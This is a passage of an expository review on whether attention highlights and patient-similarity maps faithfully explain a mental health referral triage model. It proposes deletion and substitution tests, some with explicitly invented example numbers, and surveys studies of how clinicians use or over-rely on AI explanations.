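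If a token has weight *a* and token score *c*, and the record's final score is *s*, removing it lowers the final score by *a*(*c* − *s*) / (1 − *a*), leaving aside the model's constant. Removing a heavily weighted token therefore has almost no effect if its score is close to the record's average. The formula assumes that the other tokens' numbers stay the same, but the real model's encoder recalculates them, so builders still have to run the test.

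Later work has not produced a general answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites an overview of the debate, which concludes that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that explanation methods often disagree with one another, so agreement with another method is a weak test of any of them. It also quotes other researchers who ask why anyone worries about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to measure importance already exist. One reason is that the triage model produces attention weights anyway, so using them takes little extra computation. But builders of a triage model only need to explain one model on one task, and they can test that directly. Retraining the Oxford model with equal weights would be a good start. If its F1 score stayed near 0.938, there would be little point in showing clinicians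 the weights.

### Tests on clinical text

The closest published evidence comes from tests of PLM-ICD, a medical coding model that uses the same attention formula as the Oxford model. Li and colleagues tested it alongside CAML and LAAT on four sets of discharge summaries. For each model, they deleted the most heavily weighted tokens, or kept only those, and measured how much precision fell among its five or eight top-ranked codes.

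PLM-ICD did well with only the highlighted text. When it had 200 tokens, between 11 and 16 per cent of the input, its precision fell by about 10 per cent on the 50 most common codes and 25 per cent on the full set. But deleting its highlights reduced its performance less than deleting LAAT's highlights reduced LAAT's, and on the older datasets the same was true of CAML. Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD's pretraining helps it find the relevant information in whatever text remains. If the Oxford model behaves the same way, its highlights may contain good evidence for the recommendation without being necessary for it. The main results don't include a comparison with 200 randomly selected tokens, so they don't show how much of PLM-ICD's success with the highlighted text is due to the attention weights.

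The same highlights poorly matched the evidence that medical professionals had marked, with F1 scores of only 0.07 to 0.09 when the researchers allowed matching words anywhere in the document. The number of highlighted tokens explains part of this. The annotators marked roughly 13 tokens per code, so if the scoring works code by code, a 200-token highlight could score at most 0.12, even if it included all 13. In the experiment with 50-token highlights, the limit would be about 0.41, but PLM-ICD still scored 0.12.

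Edin and colleagues compared attention with other explanation methods on a modified PLM-ICD, including gradients, removing one word at a time, and a new method called AttInGrad. They trained the model in five ways, ten times each, and tested it on discharge summaries in which professional coders had marked the evidence. AttInGrad multiplies a token's attention weight by a second score, the size of the product of its gradient and its input vector, so a token needs a high value on both to rank highly. Its explanations were more plausible and more faithful than those from attention.

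Their best combination was AttInGrad applied to a model trained to make predictions with about 90 per cent of its input masked. They compared it with a model trained to focus its attention on the coders' evidence. Plausibility was similar on most measures, but the second model's sufficiency score was twice as high, meaning that its highlights were much less adequate on their own. Training a model to highlight what experts would highlight doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the masked model was trained on incomplete text and the sufficiency test also uses incomplete text. Edin and colleagues themselves criticise earlier work for using a related deletion score to compare different models.

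*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) examined the plausibility of AttInGrad in more detail, using models from the same research. The test set contained 586 marked passages in 61 summaries. The better model highlighted at least one token of the human evidence in about 80 per cent of cases, but few highlights matched exactly. When nothing matched, two of the researchers compared the wording and found that about half of the highlights had the same meaning as the human evidence. Models also missed more codes when they highlighted fewer words, so a very short highlight may be a warning sign in triage too.

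The study also shows that the human standard is uncertain. One team of coders marked just enough evidence to justify each code, and another marked everything relevant. Where both teams assigned the same code to the same note, the first team's evidence should have been included in the second's, but it was in only 55 of 331 cases. A low plausibility score may therefore mean only that the model and one particular team chose different evidence.

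A highlight can look wrong to everyone and still be faithful to the model. *Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024) describes a model that put heavy weight on "and" when it assigned a code for an infected surgical wound. The study used dictionary learning, in which a second network breaks down a token's list of numbers into a few active features from a set of thousands. One feature active in this "and" represented the failure of wounds to heal, which the encoder had presumably picked up from the surrounding words. Among heavily weighted stop words (common words such as "and"), these features identified the right code 91 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a random method. Such a highlight doesn't help a clinician, however, unless the display also shows where the information came from.

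Wu and colleagues then altered the numbers of the highlighted tokens and measured the effect on the probabilities of all the codes.

| Change to the highlighted tokens | Average fall for the most probable code | Total change for all other codes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all their numbers | 0.834 | 2.6 |
| Remove the active dictionary features | 0.837 | 2.6 |
| Add random noise | 0.845 | 387.9 |

All three score very well on the usual measure of comprehensiveness. But noise also disrupted thousands of other codes, so a large fall in one code's probability doesn't show that the change removed evidence for that code in particular. For the same reason, a triage test should record the probabilities for all five teams.

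In the sufficiency test, keeping only the most heavily weighted tokens left the top code's probability almost unchanged, but so did replacing them with random numbers. Wu and colleagues don't explain why. Without the random comparison, the attention highlights would have seemed almost perfect. The researchers also made these changes after the encoder had processed the whole document. This avoids broken text, but the remaining tokens still contained information from the removed words, so the test can't show that the highlighted words alone were enough.

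### Evidence written by language models

Builders can also ask a generative language model to quote the evidence for a recommendation. In tests by Li and colleagues, quotations from Google's Gemini 2 Flash matched the human evidence much better than PLM-ICD's attention-based highlights did, with an F1 score of 0.37 against 0.09. Adding a few human examples to the instructions improved the quotations further.

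These scores measure only plausibility. Gemini was given a code and asked to find text that supported it, so its quotations can't show how PLM-ICD reached that code. A triage display could still use these quotations if it described them accurately, for example as "passages that may support this team, found by a separate program". Builders should also ask the program for evidence supporting a team that would clearly be wrong. If that evidence is equally persuasive, clinicians can't use the program's quotations to check the recommendation.

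A model that makes the recommendation itself might do better. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write each piece of evidence before the code it supports. About 99 per cent of the evidence appeared word for word in the document, and about three-quarters overlapped with what human coders had marked. Including evidence in the training examples also made the codes more accurate, raising F1 from 0.37 to 0.44 when the researchers trained on 248 complete documents alone.

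That improvement suggests that writing the evidence helps the model, but it doesn't show that a given quotation led to a given code. The model still has the whole document when it chooses the code, so it could base that choice on something it didn't quote. An exact quotation shows only that the model didn't invent the words. Zhang and colleagues say their benchmark can assess "evidence faithfulness", but the evidence scores they report measure exact copying and agreement with human coders.

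Builders can test faithfulness in two simple ways. They can delete the quoted sentence and its copies from the record and run the model again. They can also interrupt the model after it has written its evidence, replace that evidence with another patient's, and let it continue. If the recommendation stays the same in both tests, the quotation probably had little effect on it.

### What language models rely on in emergency triage

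*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) shows why a list of good evidence isn't enough. The study tested six language models on emergency department triage. Each model rated urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5 at five points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient, first after four turns, which contained the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming).

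The main score was a form of kappa that penalises large errors most. It is 1 for perfect agreement with the correct ratings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with completed records. They did worse with conversations at every point, and mostly did not improve as they received more information. The researchers then altered 425 simulated conversations to find out why.

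| Change to the conversation | Effect on agreement with the correct ratings |
|---|---|
| Remove the chief complaint | Changed by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first point, and the effect persisted |
| Move the chief complaint to the end | Same as removal until the complaint appeared, then back to normal |
| Shuffle pairs of turns | Changed for every model at every point |
| Remove blocks of later turns | Almost no change |

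Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint. The second row suggests that the models depended more on the complaint's content than on its position at the beginning, since the complaint worked just as well at the end. Builders could run the same check on the Oxford model, which starts with the newest note, by moving that note to the end of the record.

The later turns affected the models' output in the wrong direction, although the last row could be read as showing no effect. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could obtain, the probability of the correct rating typically fell by a factor of between 2 and 6 over the conversation. A test that counts only final ratings can miss such effects.

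The models could also find relevant evidence without using it well. Two of them correctly listed more warning signs for the most urgent patients than for the least urgent. But with models free to choose when to commit to a rating, the best scored only 0.30 on a sample of 50 conversations, while three expert clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94. A triage model could likewise show a clinician an accurate list of symptoms and still base its recommendation on something else.

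Language models wrote most of the conversations, although 50 written by clinicians gave similar results. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which newer versions have since replaced. Rating urgency is also a different task from choosing a mental health team, so the findings may not carry over to the Oxford model. The method can still be applied to that model, because anyone who can edit a record can remove, move or shuffle parts of it.

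### A test protocol

Builders can combine these methods to test the exact highlights that clinicians will see. They should use records left out of training, include as many as possible from each team, and fix the colour threshold before they start.

1. Set a random baseline. For each record, choose 19 random sets of unshaded passages that match the highlights in number and length. Delete each set separately and record all five teams' probabilities.
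2. Delete the highlighted passages, together with any near-identical copies. Count the records in which this lowers the recommended team's log-odds more than all 19 random deletions do. If the highlights were no better than chance, this would happen in about 5 per cent of records. The random deletions should include copies too, and the builders should repeat the comparison with only the selected text kept.
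3. Substitute a single clinical fact. Change "hears voices" to "has never heard voices" wherever it appears, for example, or an age of 24 to 74. Before the test, clinicians should write down which team each change ought to favour. This leaves readable text, unlike most deletions, but an edited fact may contradict the rest of the record, so a clinician should check each one. A change of wording that keeps the meaning, such as "reports hearing voices", should have almost no effect.
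4. Remove administrative cues. Replace the names of teams, clinics, buildings and staff with neutral labels, and count how many recommendations change. In a second version, insert the name of a different team's clinic and see whether the recommendation follows it. This step also helps to reveal whether notes written after a team accepted the patient have leaked into the data.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

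| Result | Psychosis team | Older adults' team |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the highlights beats all 19 random deletions | 62% | 9% |
| Changing a fact moves the probability as clinicians expected | 81% | 40% |
| Removing administrative cues changes the recommendation | 4% | 31% |

For the psychosis team, the highlights usually mark text that affects the recommendation, and the model mostly responds to clinical facts as it should. The display could describe the shading as "text that often affects this recommendation". For the older adults' team, the highlights identify such text little better than chance, and almost a third of the recommendations depend on names and places. The builders should retrain the model on records with names and places removed, then repeat all four steps before showing clinicians that team's highlights.

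## Reading the map and the highlights together

Taylor and colleagues demonstrated the two displays on four fictional examples: a mental state examination that suggests psychosis, a summary of a team meeting, three short notes that point to dementia, and an administrative note about falls. In their commentary, they don't give any of the five probabilities, describe where the patient's cross falls on any of the maps, or state outright which team the model recommended. They discuss the shading of only two examples, the meeting summary and the dementia notes.

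A clinician using the prototype would also have to interpret the panels without much help. For each panel, the clinician may be tempted to make an assumption that a small edit to the note could test. Taylor and colleagues report no such edits, so the results below are invented.

### A patient who denies hearing voices

A mental state examination summarises a patient's signs and symptoms at one appointment. In this example, the patient is an unshaven, distracted man who is almost certain that other people are monitoring phones and internet devices. He would rather talk to the police than to mental health professionals. He says, "I'm not hearing anything, let alone voices", but the examiner sees him quietly telling someone that "they don't need to know that" and concludes that he is hallucinating. At the end of the note, the examiner describes his symptoms as consistent with a psychotic episode.

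Taylor and colleagues consider the early psychosis team a reasonable choice. It is, but the note lacks the man's age and psychiatric history, which the team would need. According to Oxford Health's *Early Intervention in Psychosis (EIP) service*, the team helps people after a first episode and takes adult referrals aged 18 to 65. A cross deep in the psychosis cluster would make him look typical of the team's patients, but it would not show his age or history.

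A clinician who skims the page might take dark shading on "voices" to mean that the patient reported hearing them. A clinician who reads the whole sentence might assume the model considered both the patient's denial and the behaviour that contradicts it.

To test this, a builder could cut the words "let alone voices which is what you mean right?" and leave the rest of the denial. The man still denies the symptom and the examiner still observes it, so the probability for the psychosis team should barely change. If it fell from 0.95 to 0.70, the model would be relying on the word "voices" even though the patient used it in a denial. If it stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because "auditory hallucinations" and "psychotic episode" are still in the note and may be enough on their own to keep the probability high.

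### A first presentation after ten years of symptoms

The meeting summary is untidy, as real records often are. It mentions referrals from both a consultant and a GP. An independent psychiatric opinion once gave a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, yet the summary calls this the client's "first presentation of psychosis". He is the patient who stood on a railway track. He has had hallucinations for more than ten years, and in the past two months the voices have become so much worse that he sleeps in fields. He has also become increasingly suicidal.

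Taylor and colleagues present this patient as a likely referral to the early psychosis team and report that the heaviest weights appear to fall on clear signs of schizophrenia. Those signs distinguish him from most patients of the other four teams, but they don't establish that the psychosis team would take him. His ten years of symptoms may not rule him out. Sussex Partnership, another NHS trust, sets its limit by treatment. According to its *Information for health professionals*, the service accepts people at their first presentation who have had no treatment for psychosis, or less than six months of it.

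The summary doesn't record whether anyone treated him after the earlier diagnosis, so the clinician needs to ask the GP. Neither panel would prompt the clinician to do so. The signs of schizophrenia could be shaded equally dark whether he had never taken medication or had taken it for years.

Suppose a builder adds the sentence "He has taken antipsychotic medication for eight years." The patient would no longer qualify for the psychosis team under the Sussex criteria. The model might still give that team a high probability, because the other four teams suit him even less and the general CMHT is not one of the model's options. An unchanged recommendation would therefore be no evidence that he is still eligible.

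He also needs an urgent assessment, whichever team treats him later. The model cannot recommend a crisis team, so the clinician should deal with the suicide risk before looking at either panel.

### A dementia record that names the next team

The third example combines notes by three professionals. A woman with high blood pressure has had several transient ischaemic attacks (brief interruptions of the blood supply to the brain), and a scan shows changes consistent with dementia. A neuropsychology referral describes 22 months of worsening memory, during which she has spoken to her husband and daughter as if they were acquaintances. During a home visit, she has trouble using a can opener. Her family wonder whether she is depressed, because she became less able to manage everyday tasks after a friend's funeral.

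The older adults' team is the obvious choice. Oxfordshire Mind's *Central Oxfordshire Older Adult Community Mental Health Team (CMHT) (Oxford)* describes a service for people over 65 with mental health problems or dementia, and for younger people with dementia. The record doesn't give her age, but this matters less than it did for the man with psychosis.

Taylor and colleagues report that the model gave weight to a large part of this record, especially the plan for her memory problems and the next steps. They offer this as an example of the model picking out relevant text. But the plans also name services. One arranges a follow-up with a memory clinic consultant, and another requests help from the "older adult community team". If those names are among the darkest words, the model may just be repeating a colleague's decision about where she should go. That would usually produce the right answer,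 but the clinician would learn nothing from it, and if the colleague had chosen badly, the model would repeat the mistake.

Changing "older adult community team" to "community team" would test whether the recommendation depended on the team's name, because the change leaves every symptom in place. If the probability for the older adults' team fell sharply, the recommendation would have depended heavily on the name.

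The shading could also make dementia look like a settled diagnosis, when the clinic has yet to confirm it. The family's question about depression still needs an answer, even if it doesn't affect the choice of team.

### A former team and a disputed answer

The administrative note is under 90 words. Its writer has reviewed notes from a learning disability team (the usual NHS term for intellectual disability). The patient needs a falls assessment and occupational therapy, which helps people manage everyday activities, and the home now appears to have grab rails. The writer ends by reporting no apparent problem with cognition "that would modify risks".

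Taylor and colleagues designed this note to make the patient's previous team the obvious answer. They argue that the need for occupational therapy and the signs of frailty point to the older adults' team instead. This is debatable, because the note includes neither the patient's age nor any mental illness. In Wales, Hywel Dda University Health Board tells referrers that its older adults' team will not accept people with learning disabilities unless they also have an age-related mental health disorder. Oxford may be more flexible, since Oxford Health promises in its leaflet *Older adult community mental health teams* to assess social care needs as well as mental health.

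The authors' answer looks unusual compared with past referrals in Oxford. Taylor reports that a referral received first by the intellectual disability team had a 0.66 probability of staying there and a 0.039 probability of going on to the older adults' team. But these figures cover all of the team's referrals, few of which may resemble this one.

The commentary doesn't discuss the shading here, so it is unclear whether the model responded to the old team's name, the falls or the word "cognition". Two separate edits would help. One rewrites the opening as "Patient with a learning disability. Notes reviewed from previous team", which removes the team's name but keeps the clinical fact. The other deletes the sentence about cognition. Here are some invented results:

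| Version of the note | Older adults' team | Intellectual disability team |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Team's name removed, disability kept | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Sentence about cognition deleted | 0.30 | 0.63 |

In this example, the old team's name made the model more likely to recommend that team, although the patient's disability hadn't changed. The last row is more worrying, because deleting a statement that cognition is not a problem should not make the older adults' team much less likely. The drop in probability suggests that the model treats any mention of cognition as a sign of dementia.

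The sentence means only that the writer saw no cognitive problem that would change the risk of falling in a home with these adaptations, not that the patient's cognition is normal.

### A procedure for the two panels

Clinicians should read the newest note and the latest risk assessment first, and choose a provisional team before they look at the panels. They can then judge each panel against the model's recommendation:

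- The map agrees if most of the nearest past patients went to the recommended team. A list of neighbours from the full embedding space is better for this than the drawing, because t-SNE can put a patient in the wrong place.
- The highlights agree if the darkest passages, read as whole sentences, give a current clinical reason for choosing that team. Denied symptoms, relatives' symptoms, addresses and the names of services don't count.

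| Map | Highlights | Possible explanation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agree | A typical case, or an error that affects both panels | Check the team's entry criteria and the unshaded text, then decide |
| Agrees | Disagree | The model relied on a name or place, or the useful evidence is spread thinly | Look for a clinical reason in the full record; if there is none, disregard the recommendation |
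| Disagrees | Agree | The patient fits two teams, or the map is distorted | Compare the probabilities and the evidence for both teams, and speak to the other team if doubt remains |
| Disagrees | Disagree | The patient may be unlike those in the training data | Triage from the notes alone and report the case to the builders |

The dementia record could fall into the second row. If the darkest text were only the name of the older adults' team, the highlights would count as disagreeing under this rule, even though the recommendation was correct. The clinician would then find the memory problems in the rest of the record and choose the same team for a better reason.

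### Why agreement is weak confirmation

Both panels come from the same model. The weights shown as highlights also shape the summaries that determine the recommendation and the patient's position on the map. If the encoder gives "voices" nearly the same numbers whether a patient reports or denies them, the word may get a large weight and move the cross towards the psychosis patients. The two panels would then agree only because of a single mistake.

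An example with invented numbers shows how much the map's agreement can raise the probability that a recommendation is right. Suppose the model is right about 80 of every 100 referrals, odds of 4 to 1, and the map agrees with 90 per cent of the right recommendations and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. When the map agrees, the odds triple to 12 to 1, and the probability rises from 80 to about 92 per cent.

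If the highlights had the same rates as the map and their errors were independent of the map's, agreement from both panels would raise the odds that the recommendation is right to 36 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. But if the highlights agree whenever the map does, the probability stays at 92 per cent. The map itself may add very little. If it agrees with 95 per cent of the right recommendations and 90 per cent of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the probability only from 80 to 81 per cent.

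Builders can estimate these rates from the evaluation records. A program can count how often the nearest patients on the map went to the recommended team, separately for right and wrong recommendations. Clinicians would have to judge the highlighted passages without knowing which recommendations were right. The best Oxford model made so few errors that the rates for wrong recommendations would be imprecise.

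Information that the model didn't use, such as what the GP says about past treatment when called, provides better confirmation. A colleague who reads the record without seeing the recommendation can also catch errors that the map and the highlights share.

### Limits of the demonstration

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the model can "seemingly" highlight relevant information. Taylor omits "seemingly" in the thesis, despite reporting no further test of the four notes and warning elsewhere that the system's interpretability is hard to establish. In both versions, the evidence is that the shaded text looks sensible to the researchers, which supports the highlights' plausibility but not their faithfulness to how the model works.

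The notes made success more likely. One of the researchers, a clinician, wrote them to represent typical kinds of note, and the researchers describe the meeting summary and the dementia record as clear examples for their teams. They show no case in which the displays failed. Even four successes on randomly chosen real referrals would leave a failure rate as high as 53 per cent plausible, since that rate would produce four successes in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The notes also contain no addresses or names of buildings, so the problem that Taylor found in real records could not arise.

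Another limitation is that the examples are short. Taylor and colleagues argue that such examples show the minimum performance to expect, because the model has so little context. This is reasonable for the recommendations, which were more accurate for longer records, but not for the highlights, whose main purpose is to help clinicians find evidence in a long record. A clinician can read the falls note in half a minute without highlights, whereas the average Oxford instance has 6,420 tokens.

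No clinician used the displays to triage a patient in this demonstration, so it did not measure speed, accuracy or misplaced trust. A more demanding version would use notes written by clinicians outside the project, including notes for patients who suit none of the five teams. The researchers would record the expected team before running the model, then publish all five probabilities and every failure.

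## Trying the displays with clinicians

Taylor and colleagues planned a study combining measurements with interviews to test whether clinicians find the map and the highlights acceptable and useful. No results seem to have appeared. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues, from the same research programme, still described the triage model as proof-of-concept work and suggested clinicians as participants for future research. The evidence on how clinicians use such displays therefore comes from other tools used for other decisions.

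### Four gains to measure separately

The displays might help clinicians in four ways, and each needs its own measure.

| Possible gain | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Finding evidence faster | Time taken to find the important passages, and how many the clinician misses |
| Justifying a decision | Whether a colleague or patient can follow the reasons and spot a weak one |
| Noticing a wrong recommendation | Share of wrong recommendations rejected, and share of right ones rejected |
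| Deciding better overall | Share of patients sent to the right team, with and without the displays |

These gains don't always go together. Clinicians may find evidence faster because they skip the unshaded text, and a highlighted passage can help a clinician justify sending a patient to the wrong team. A clinician who rejects every recommendation will catch all the wrong ones but get no benefit from the right ones.

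Many studies ask whether clinicians like or trust a display, but the answers are a poor substitute for any of these measures. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) describes a pilot study of mostly nurses. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected about one in six of the right ones. A 2025 review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together. Without all three, it is hard to tell why a tool helped or failed.

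### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. In interviews lasting 45 to 60 minutes, each clinician considered an imaginary tool. For the intensive-care clinicians it was an alarm for a cardiac arrest they hadn't suspected, and for the emergency clinicians it was a triage score that put an apparently well patient in a high-risk category.

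The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, one of the purposes Taylor et al. also give for the highlights. They wanted to know which facts about the patient had produced a prediction so they could compare these with their own judgement, especially when they disagreed with the tool. They would accept a model that was sometimes wrong if they knew where it was likely to fail, for example because it lacked information about part of the patient's history. They also wanted a measure of certainty. Whether they would keep using a tool depended largely on whether it kept proving right about their own patients.

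The clinicians were less interested in seeing similar patients, which is roughly what the patient map offers. Some thought this could help with a diagnosis, but they did not want it for decisions under time pressure. They also pointed out that two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes. Some wanted to know what clinicians had done for the similar patients and how it turned out, but the Oxford map shows only which team accepted each one. The objection about time may matter less for community referrals, which teams seldom have to settle within minutes. The ten clinicians were a convenience sample who already knew about machine learning, and none had used the tools they discussed.

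*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) reports more recent interviews with hospital doctors and nurses. Six of them said the need for an explanation depended on how complex the patient or the decision was. One nurse thought that a prediction about when a bed would become free needed less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia. A senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would make them rethink their own view, which is risky if the explanation is not faithful to the model.

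Some physicians distrust the records a model uses. Shulha, Hovdebo and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked seven physicians in Montreal which of three COVID-19 tools would be worth building. The physicians strongly disapproved of one that would screen for infection using free text, such as emergency triage notes, because the notes could be wrong or incomplete. They preferred a tool that predicted the need for intensive care from chest X-rays. Highlights don't address this concern about the notes, because they show which words the model weighted but not whether the notes are accurate or complete.

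Two features that physicians liked in the X-ray tool would suit a triage display. The heatmap showed only the patches accounting for 90 per cent of the risk score, and physicians could switch it off.

Builders can't safely guess what clinicians will want. Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, trained a neural network to predict whether patients with heart failure would die within a year. They showed 14 doctors different sequences of information about the model and its predictions, and the doctors rated their confidence in the model. Thirty machine-learning experts predicted that an average doctor would be most confident after seeing everything except the training method, but the doctors gave higher ratings to four other sequences.

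For individual patients, the doctors' confidence rose most when they could change a patient's details and see how the risk score changed. Learning whether the patient had survived added little. The experts had predicted the opposite. When doctors saw general information about the model, such as its data and accuracy, they were less confident after the longest sequence than after some shorter ones. The sample was too small for statistically significant results, and Lahav and colleagues planned to recruit more people.

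Their method also has a risk that a larger sample would not remove. Their program learned which sequence produced the most confidence in the model, without checking whether that confidence was warranted. A triage display tuned this way could become more persuasive without any change in the quality of the recommendations.

### How clinicians use similar displays

*VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a display designed with six clinicians at a Chinese children's hospital. The display accompanies a model that predicts complications after heart surgery. It lists the factors that raised or lowered the predicted risk and links each one to the patient's original records. All six clinicians wanted these links. One estimated that finding the records without any clues would take 10 to 20 minutes. This supports linking highlighted excerpts to the full notes, although the researchers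 didn't time the search.

Cheng and colleagues describe two case studies. In the first, a doctor with ten years' experience examined a prediction that a baby was at high risk. The longest bars in the display were for the length of the operation and the time on a heart-lung machine, and he said this was "exactly what I expected". He then set each value to normal, and the prediction barely changed. He also noticed a sudden drop in the baby's pulse that he thought important, but the display mostly marked a later part of the operation as influential. He still judged the prediction trustworthy.

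In the second case, a doctor with 20 years' experience read the records first and thought complications unlikely, but the model predicted them. The display showed that a blood measurement she had never used to judge this risk contributed heavily to the prediction. She decided it might be a risk factor that doctors overlook and wanted to study it further.

Both doctors found something that didn't fit their expectations and gave the model the benefit of the doubt. They may have been right, but two cases can't show this, and both doctors had helped develop the system. The case studies are more useful for showing how an explanation can reassure someone who has just seen evidence against the model.

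The closest match to the Oxford displays is a clinical coding system that shows a heatmap over the text and a list of similar past records. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, tested it with nine coders, who all coded the same ten records. Each coder worked either by hand, with the AI's suggested codes alone, or with the full system.

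Both AI versions cut coding time by about 30 to 40 per cent, to 10 to 12 minutes per record. Coders took slightly longer with the full system than with the suggestions alone, perhaps because they used the extra functions, but their recall and precision were better. Senior coders using the full system scored 0.95 on both measures. Interns also improved but still did worse than the AI alone. In interviews, the coders welcomed the similar records and thought these might especially help less experienced staff.

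This is encouraging, since it suggests that displays can make people more accurate while slowing them only slightly. But the nine coders were divided among three versions and three levels of experience, so one unusually good coder could account for much of any difference. The full system also let coders change how confident the AI had to be before it suggested a code. Gao and colleagues didn't test the heatmap or the similar records separately, so either might have contributed nothing. They counted how many mistakes in the hospital's records the coders corrected, but not how many of the AI's own mistakes the coders accepted.

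Long records may be harder to display well. In *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data*, Hancox, Wong and colleagues (2026) surveyed seven clinicians about a model that predicts from a person's health records whether they will need a hip replacement within five years. The display draws the person's history as a graph, with a point for each recorded code, coloured by its influence on the prediction. Each clinician saw four versions of the display for each of five patients.

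| Did the graphs help with ... | Clinicians' answers |
|---|---|
| Understanding the model? | 1 greatly, 2 moderately, 3 slightly, 1 neutral |
| Making clinical decisions? | 1 very useful, 1 somewhat useful, 3 neutral, 2 somewhat useless |

Satisfaction fell as the patient's history got longer. The clinicians found the graphs too crowded for a GP appointment, and Hancox and colleagues recommend a short summary of the most influential factors. Satisfaction with shaded notes could fall in the same way.

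The survey also shows why a display's popularity is a poor guide to its quality. One method received 15 of the clinicians' 35 votes for easiest to interpret, more than any other. Separately, the researchers added random noise to the model's weights and measured how much each method's picture changed. A faithful picture should change when the model does. For the version of the most popular method that the paper uses as its example, the picture changed by only 0.03 on average, compared with 15.89 for the most responsive method.

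### When the advice is wrong

To measure over-reliance, researchers have to give clinicians some wrong advice, and many don't. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), for example, used only correct advice, so a clinician who followed it blindly would have appeared to be performing very well.

A trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023 was an early large test of wrong advice with explanations. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a model with a deliberate bias. Of the 457 clinicians,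 226 also saw image explanations, which shaded the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had supposedly used. Physician's Weekly reports changes in accuracy that give these results:

| What clinicians saw | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Prediction alone | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Prediction and image explanation | 77.4% | 63.9% |

With the biased model, the explanations raised accuracy by about two percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians who saw them still did about nine points worse than they had with no model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which was a clear warning sign. Dark shading on a clinic's address would be a similar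 warning in triage, and this trial suggests that many clinicians would not act on it.

An experiment on antidepressants is closer to mental health triage. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, recruited 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician read 17 short patient descriptions and chose a drug for each patient. Five descriptions came with no recommendation, eight with a good one and four with a bad one. The researchers invented the recommendations but presented them as the output of machine-learning models. Five experts had rated every drug for every patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score was the rating of the drug they chose.

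| What clinicians saw | Good recommendation | Bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Recommendation alone | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| With an uninformative sentence | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| With four influential facts about the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| With experts' prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The four influential facts are the nearest equivalent to highlighted notes. Clinicians shown these facts with a bad recommendation had the lowest score in the table, and the only one significantly below the score with no recommendation, so showing the facts did not protect them from bad advice. But their score was not significantly lower than the score for a bad recommendation alone, so the experiment doesn't prove that the facts made bad advice more harmful.

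Overall, the recommendations barely changed the average score, which was 0.356 with them and 0.357 without. Across all the explanation types, good recommendations raised the average by 0.027 and bad ones lowered it by 0.058, but there were two good recommendations for every bad one, so the effects nearly cancelled out. Following every recommendation would have given a score of 0.667.

The clinicians' ratings reflected little of this. Clinicians were about equally confident in their choices in every condition. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those with no familiarity. Yet those with more familiarity tended to rate the recommendations as more useful. Jacobs and colleagues used very short descriptions and told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different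 model, so clinicians had no chance to learn when to trust any one model.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose without one. When the recommendation came with an explanation, a list of the most important variables, the shift was 85 ml an hour. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition.

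The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, but the ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that such ratings are a valid way to evaluate explanations. Their experiment had no agreed correct dose and included no deliberately wrong advice, so it measured influence but not benefit. A later simulation, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), included unsafe recommendations. Physicians changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's advice, a figure that combines safe and unsafe recommendations.

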